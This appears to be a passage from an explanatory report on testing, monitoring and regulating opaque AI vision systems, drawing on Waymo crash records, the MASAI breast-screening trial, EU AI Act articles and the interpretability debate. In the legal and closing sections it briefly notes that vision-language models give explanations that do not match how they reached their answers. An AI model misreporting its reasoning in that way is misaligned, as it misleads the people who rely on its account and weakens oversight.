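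These totals all combine many versions of Waymo's software. They are good evidence that the company has run a safe service so far, but weaker evidence that its latest version is safe.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers always leave some doubt about whether the two drove under the same conditions. A randomised trial removes most of that doubt. It assigns the new system at random, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to record.

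The best example for a vision system is MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden.

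In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the system to help find suspicious areas.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The final paper's rates imply about 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it.

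Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. Screening either missed these cancers or they grew quickly afterwards.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
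|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed by a small margin. Contrary to AusDoc's headline, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The trial included almost 106,000 women, but there were only about 175 interval cancers to compare.

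The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises if screening finds more harmless cancers. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Early treatment may still help many of these women, but showing that would require longer follow-up.

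These results do not depend on knowing what the AI system looks for. If it had relied on a shortcut that made it miss cancers, those cancers would have appeared among the interval cancers and counted against it. But the results apply to the whole procedure, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. They do not show that the system could work alone, or that it would help in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

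### Groups, hospitals and altered images

A model can do well on average but badly for one group of people, and testing groups separately leaves fewer images for each. By the 3/n rule, if a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 images, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% overall. If only 60 of those images show people with very dark skin, the bound for them is 5%. Dividing the images by five age bands, four levels of breast density and three types of machine gives 60 groups of 50 images each. A tester who checks each group for a difference at the usual 5% level should expect about three false alarms.

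Subgroup results can still be informative if the trial is large. In the MASAI trial, the gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and breast densities. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

When a hospital wants to know whether a model will work there, the relevant n is the number of hospitals where it was tested. If a model has done well at ten hospitals, the upper bound on the share of hospitals where it fails is 26%, however many images each supplied. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, but it is only approximate for such small numbers.) Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a failure. These bounds assume that the hospitals are a random sample, but those that take part in studies may have better equipment or more experienced staff. The same applies to cities. None of the five in Waymo's data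 gets much snow, so another 100 million miles there would provide little evidence about driving in a Minnesota winter.

Testers can also create new conditions by altering images, which they call stress testing. Some changes should not affect the model's answer, such as a slightly darker exposure, a small rotation or a different side marker. Others should change it, such as painting healthy tissue over a tumour. The tester writes down the expected result, runs the original and the altered image through the model, and counts how often the outcome differs from the expected one. Each image serves as its own comparison, and testers don't need to know the correct diagnosis to check the harmless changes. If a new side marker changes none of 500 answers, it would probably change at most 0.6% of answers on similar images.

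Tests that alter the images can reveal differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. For example, 50 copies of one network were almost equally accurate but differed widely on pixelated photographs. Testers can also use the model's outputs alone to check whether scores rise with age among healthy people. But they can try only the changes they think of, and a real scanner may alter sharpness, contrast and noise together in a combination that none of the separate tests included.

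### Right once and right every time

Many tests ask a model each question only once, which gives little evidence of whether it would repeat its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this consistency for 18 leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most people find its 544 questions easy, and 58% of the questions include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

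The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but have small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The researchers put every question to each model six times. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
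|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If each answer were independent and had a 97% chance of being right, only about 60% of the families would pass. The real figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly, so testing one image many times is a poor substitute for testing many images.

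Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most of them involved positions, directions or miscounted objects. More reasoning barely helped with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its result on all 16 tries rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

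The failures were also hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although reviewers had checked that it was clear and followed the same logic as the others. Questions that were harder for people were not harder for the models, which did slightly worse on the original questions that all four human testers had solved (89%) than on those that one tester had missed (93%).

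The percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they were not tested 16 times.

### Monitoring after release

Since no test covers every condition, makers and regulators also have to watch a system once it is in use. Waymo's reports to the federal government show the kind of failure this can uncover. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had begun testing on freeways, but this car was not qualified for them. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth, a Honda SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people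 in the truck complained of back pain.

Understanding AI found this report while reviewing 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo may have been at fault, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. Waymo's excellent crash rates alone would not have revealed this pattern.

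Crash reports also miss failures that do not cause a crash. In March 2026, a passenger wrote on Reddit that a Waymo in Miami had reached the edge of its permitted area, braked hard and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes while cars swerved around it without crashing. Regulators also need to know how far the cars drive, but companies do not have to report that. Waymo publishes its mileage, but most of its competitors do not, so IIHS considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

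In medicine, the main obstacle to testing such a system is that results arrive late. Suppose a screening programme has MASAI's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and a change of equipment doubles it. The programme would need results from about 5,000 women to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, and those results could take up to two years. Tracking the model's scores is faster. If the share of women with a score of 10 jumps in the week after a new machine arrives, something has changed, though the scores alone cannot show whether the model has become worse.

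### Which changes matter

A trial supports using a system under conditions like those of the trial. Conditions differ between hospitals and from year to year, so somebody has to judge which differences matter. If a model were known to measure only the width of the heart, a hospital could reason that a new contrast setting would do little harm as long as the heart's outline stayed clear. When nobody knows the strategy, the hospital cannot rule out that the contrast setting, the brand of the machine or the way staff position the patient affects the model's output.

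The safest response is to keep the system within the conditions it was tested in, and to retest it whenever those conditions change. This is why an approval may name particular machines, and why Waymo qualifies its cars for freeways separately. Retesting can take years. The last woman joined the MASAI trial in December 2022 and the final results came out in January 2026, and software makers can release several new versions in that time. A hospital could run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms and compare their scores within days. If the scores hardly differ, the trial's results probably apply to the new version too, for mammograms like the stored ones. If they differ a good deal, the hospital needs new evidence on how many cancers the new version misses.

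## What laws ask for, and whether explanation is the right demand

A law could require the maker of a vision system to state the model's strategy, to give users certain information, or to prove that the system performs well. A system that nobody can explain may still meet the last two. The table sorts the main European, American and UN rules by what they require. The GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

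| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information for users | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, with the information it needs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of a decision and the AI's role in it | Date of application was 2 August 2026 |
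| GDPR, as the EU's top court reads it | Explanation of the procedure and the result | In force |
| US review of medical devices | Proof of performance | In force |
| Transparency principles for medical devices (2024) | Information for users, and the model's logic if available | Voluntary |
| UN rules on automated driving | Proof of performance, set out as an argument | In force for lane keeping; broader rules reached draft form in January 2026 |

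### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance.

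*Article 13*, in the European Commission's official text as amended, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. The maker must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

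Suppose a company sold Mirai, the mammogram risk model, in the EU. It could meet most of Article 13 without knowing Mirai's strategy, by reporting a five-year AUC of 0.71, weaker results for Black women and the types of machine used in testing. It would have to warn about badly positioned breasts only because researchers had noticed the problem with a simpler copy of the model. A maker who knows less about a model can foresee fewer of its failures, so its list of warnings may be shorter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, from the act's preamble, goes further than Article 13 and says that users should be able to understand how the system works. But the preamble guides how the articles are read and creates no duty of its own.

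The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. None of this strictly requires knowing the model's strategy, although noticing a malfunction is harder without that knowledge.

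For face searches at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The second check also adds less protection than it seems to, because a search through a large database picks out strangers who look alike, and the same resemblance can mislead both checkers. If each checker wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, both would confirm 9% of them if their mistakes were unrelated, but up to 30% if the resemblance misled them both.

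The European Commission's *Article 86* applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision seriously affects someone. That person has the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". For example, a stadium might turn a man away because a camera matched his face to a photograph of a banned fan. The stadium could explain that the similarity score was above its threshold, that two employees confirmed the match, and that the ban dates from a fight in 2024. This would probably satisfy Article 86, although nobody could say which features of his face produced the score.

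Article 86 does not cover a patient whose mammogram is read by an AI system, because medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. The law firm Steptoe notes that it also excludes safety components for road traffic and for supplies such as water and electricity. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle laws, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly.

### The new dates

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Reed Smith points out that medical devices remain in the high-risk category but machinery has moved out of it.

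The new law also allows the European Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14 for products where other EU laws protect people at least as well, and the Commission has until August 2027 to decide how. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. Retraining a network on new images would be a hard case, because it can change the network's strategy without changing its design.

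The amendment did not change Article 86's start date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems covers Article 86 too. Anyone who invokes the article now can expect a dispute about whether it applies yet.

### The ruling on automated decisions

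The Court of Justice of the European Union has come closest to requiring disclosure of a model's strategy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

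The court held that the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

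The word "actually" matters because, according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested she was creditworthy, while its real assessment had found the opposite. The CJEU held that the firm would have to explain any such difference. A plausible account is therefore not enough if it doesn't match the real decision. Vision-language models raise the same problem when the reasons they give don't match how they reached their answers.

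A firm cannot refuse to explain simply because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the firm must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but under an earlier ruling, a score counts as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily (law firm Arthur Cox, 2025). If a hospital let a risk score determine who gets further scans, the ruling might apply even if a doctor signed the decision letter.

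This ruling is harder to apply to an image model than to a credit score. Suppose a bank's app compares a customer's selfie with her passport photograph and automatically refuses to open an account. The bank can tell her which two pictures it used, how the program compares them and how far the result was from the threshold, but not which difference between the pictures counted against her. A court might accept that information as the procedure and principles, or might find that it fails to explain the result.

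The bank could try the court's suggestion and show her a counterfactual image, an altered selfie that the app would have accepted. A firm can change only her income and recalculate her credit score, but an image generator might brighten her skin and sharpen her jaw at the same time, so the bank could not be sure which change made the difference.

### American rules for medical images

US law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, on several conditions. Two of these are that doctors can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves and that the software does not analyse medical images. Image-reading software therefore cannot qualify for the exemption by being explainable.

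The company also doesn't have to explain the model to pass the review. Most makers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the agency can set requirements that later products of the same kind must also meet. Clairity Breast took the second route, so its maker had to prove performance but didn't have to list the features behind the score.

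In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of voluntary principles. The agencies recommend that makers tell doctors, patients and others about a device's intended use, development and performance. They also recommend explaining its logic, meaning how it reached a result, "when available", so a maker can follow the principles even if the logic is unavailable. Clairity could do so by describing its tests and their limits.

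### Safety cases for automated driving

UN vehicle rules apply in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. The first UN regulation on automated driving, No. 157, took effect in 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The maker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk to the people in the car or other road users. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed much broader draft rules, which rely on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring after release.

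A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Its main claim might be that a car is safe on city streets by day. Smaller claims support it, for example that the car stops at red lights, and each needs evidence from simulations, test tracks or public roads. The maker must also argue that the evidence covers the conditions in which people will use the car.

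An end-to-end driving network can have a safety case even if nobody knows its strategy, but the case has to rely more on evidence of how the car performs. Suppose the car stops correctly at 30,000 red lights in a row. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 20 red lights a day would run two a day. The maker could argue for a much lower rate if a separate program with a human-readable rule blocked any path through a red light. That argument would depend on how reliably the program detects the lights, but nobody would need to understand the driving network.

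### Interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes adding explanations to opaque models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which cases fall in the other 10%.

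Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for important decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. She thinks such an interpretable model exists more often than most engineers assume. Training can produce many models that use different strategies but have nearly the same accuracy, and when it does, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data and show the user both.

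*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this proposal. It describes a version of BagNet, the network that adds up evidence from small patches, trained to detect even the mildest stage of diabetic retinopathy. Training penalised large evidence values, so most patches count for little. Because the network calculates its answer from a map of these values, the map shows exactly where the evidence came from.

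The team describes the interpretable network, BagNet, as performing comparably to ResNet-50, a standard opaque network. On photographs from the same source as the training images, accuracy was similar (90.6% for BagNet and 91.4% for ResNet-50), but BagNet had a lower AUC (0.904, compared with 0.935). In external validation on ten other collections, BagNet had the higher AUC on four and ResNet-50 on six.

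It was much better at pointing to visible damage. About 95% of the regions it marked contained damage that eye doctors had also marked, compared with 66% for a heat map of ResNet-50 made with Guided Backpropagation. This is one of the methods that can produce convincing heat maps whatever the network has learned.

Djoumessi and colleagues note that their design suits early retinopathy because the damage is small and local, and that it may explain advanced disease less well. Such a design also shows only where the evidence is, so it helps most when people already have words for the parts it displays. A doctor can recognise a tiny bleed in a marked patch, but in the earlier study that used BagNet to tell men's retinas from women's, nobody could name what the network had found in the patches.

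Rudin is also one of the researchers behind AsymMirai, the interpretable model that kept about four fifths of Mirai's advantage over guessing. Her rule would not forbid Mirai, since AsymMirai performs worse. A hospital would have to decide whether a clearer score is worth the extra errors. If a model relies on thousands of weak, varied cues, perhaps no interpretable model can come close to its performance.

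### Validation before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London replies that medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. He argues that theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a careful test. On this view, requiring interpretable models could cause avoidable deaths if opaque ones are more accurate.

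A treatment can do harm even when doctors can explain why it should help. Doctors used to give certain drugs to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats predicted sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors had a clear reason to expect a benefit. When researchers ran a large trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

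Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion about image models in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about one patient, because a doctor who sees a marked region usually assumes the model used whatever a doctor would have looked for there. They would reserve these methods for developers looking for faults and rely on thorough validation to protect patients.

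The philosopher Beisbart gives a scientific example of trust based on a track record. AlphaFold 2 is a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, and comparisons with data show that a large share of its predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks people are therefore justified in believing its next prediction. The MASAI trial gives similar support to AI in Swedish breast screening, within the trial's conditions.

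The most troubling case for this view comes from Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), although it involves patient records, not images. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them intensive care. Sending them home based on the prediction would have put them in danger. The researchers could not rule out that the neural network had learned the same thing, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

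External validation would probably have missed this fault, since other hospitals also treat such patients intensively. A randomised trial of the model in use could have revealed it, but only after some patients had been harmed. People who put validation first can answer that they mean this kind of trial, but reading the rules was cheaper and safer.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin has the same active ingredient every year, so evidence from a drug trial applies for longer than evidence from a trial of one version of a model.

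### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Both the AI Act's rules on oversight and Rudin's argument assume that people use a system better when they can see its reasons. Djoumessi and colleagues tested this with six ophthalmologists, who looked for retinopathy under three conditions. They worked first alone, then with the model's answer and confidence, and finally with boxes added around up to 12 regions that had counted most towards a diagnosis of disease. Each condition used 60 photographs, split equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

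| Help given | All photographs right | Healthy eyes right | Mild disease right | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| Model's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| Answer, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

The model's answer made a large difference. The boxes added only 2.8 percentage points overall and 11.6 points for mild disease, and both gains could easily be chance. But the boxes clearly made the doctors faster.

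The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about 75% of them. A doctor who copied every answer would have scored 75%, almost the same as the doctors who saw the answers without the boxes. To do much better, the doctors had to recognise when the model was wrong. The study found no significant effect on accuracy in those cases, with or without the boxes, but the doctors decided faster with the boxes than with the answer alone.

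This result is weak evidence either way. Each condition had only 15 photographs that the model got wrong, which gave 90 judgements from six doctors, so the study could have missed a change of 10 percentage points. Three of the six doctors helped write the study.

In a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American hospital clinicians use written case histories and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had trouble breathing. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps.

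Some clinicians instead saw a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Heat maps that marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have helped them notice the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the maps, and the small improvement could be chance. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary heat maps don't protect people from a bad model. It is weaker evidence about BagNet's boxes, which show more accurately what the model used.

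A law that puts a person in charge of a system does not ensure that the person will notice its mistakes, and experience only partly helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

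### Reasons for the person affected

Even if explanations rarely help doctors, a person harmed by a decision may still need one. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without reasons, people cannot tell whether a decision rests on a mistake or on discrimination, so their right to complain is of little use. BEUC wants companies to explain important decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons when they refuse to explain one. Proof of performance can't replace an explanation, because a man whom a system has wrongly identified gains nothing from hearing that it is right 99.9% of the time.

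How much a person needs to know about the model's strategy depends on whether they can check its answer in another way. The bank customer can take her passport to a branch, and the man at the stadium can show that he is someone else. Neither has to know how the network compares faces. In a criminal case, the list of other candidates and the program's error rates would help the defence more than a list of facial features.

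A prediction is harder to contest. A woman cannot produce a document today that proves her five-year risk score for breast cancer wrong, and if a second model disagrees, she cannot tell which to believe. The argument for requiring reasons is strongest for such predictions, particularly when an organisation uses them to refuse someone treatment or insurance.

Individual explanations are also a poor way to find discrimination. An image model has no entry labelled "race" for a company to disclose, and it may treat groups unequally without using race. Comparing false alarms across groups, as Lotfinia and colleagues did for chest X-rays, detects the unequal treatment directly. A regulator with access to the results can make this comparison, though a single patient cannot.

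Another solution is to give people a fresh decision that does not depend on the system. The GDPR already lets people ask for a human to step in when a decision is fully automated. This works if the human can judge the case independently, as a radiologist can with a visible tumour, but it works badly for a risk score based on patterns no radiologist can see.

### The comparison with chick sexers

People also make good decisions that they cannot explain. The best-known example is the chick sexer, who sorts day-old chicks into males and females for egg farms. Experts can sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, and many have found it hard to say how they do it. If farmers trust chick sexers because of their results, it seems unfair to require an explanation for a machine's decisions.

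People's explanations can be unreliable too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Vision-language models' explanations likewise almost never referred to left or right when an object's position had changed the models' answers. A law that accepts a doctor's stated reasons at face value and rejects a model's would apply a double standard.

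But the chick sexers' skill turned out to be fairly easy to describe once someone studied it. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar asked an expert which pictures were hard and worked out what distinguished the sexes. They then gave beginners a short instruction about where to look and which shapes to look for. The beginners' accuracy on a set of photographs rose from about 60% to 84%, comparable to that of professionals. After the similar lesson on retinas, people reached only 66%, far below the best networks, so this approach has not yet explained how those networks succeed.

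A hatchery can also check a sexer's work easily, because the chicks' sex becomes obvious within weeks, whereas a score for five-year cancer risk takes years to check. The comparison therefore supports trusting an unexplained system only where people can measure its errors about as well as a hatchery can measure a sexer's.

Human errors are also more varied. If one chick sexer develops a bad habit, the others on the team probably don't share it, and the hatchery will see that one person's results are worse. If 200 hospitals use the same model, a new scanner setting can cause the same error in all of them at once, and no hospital will stand out. A sexer who is handed a duckling will also notice that something is wrong, whereas some AI models have described X-rays that nobody gave them.
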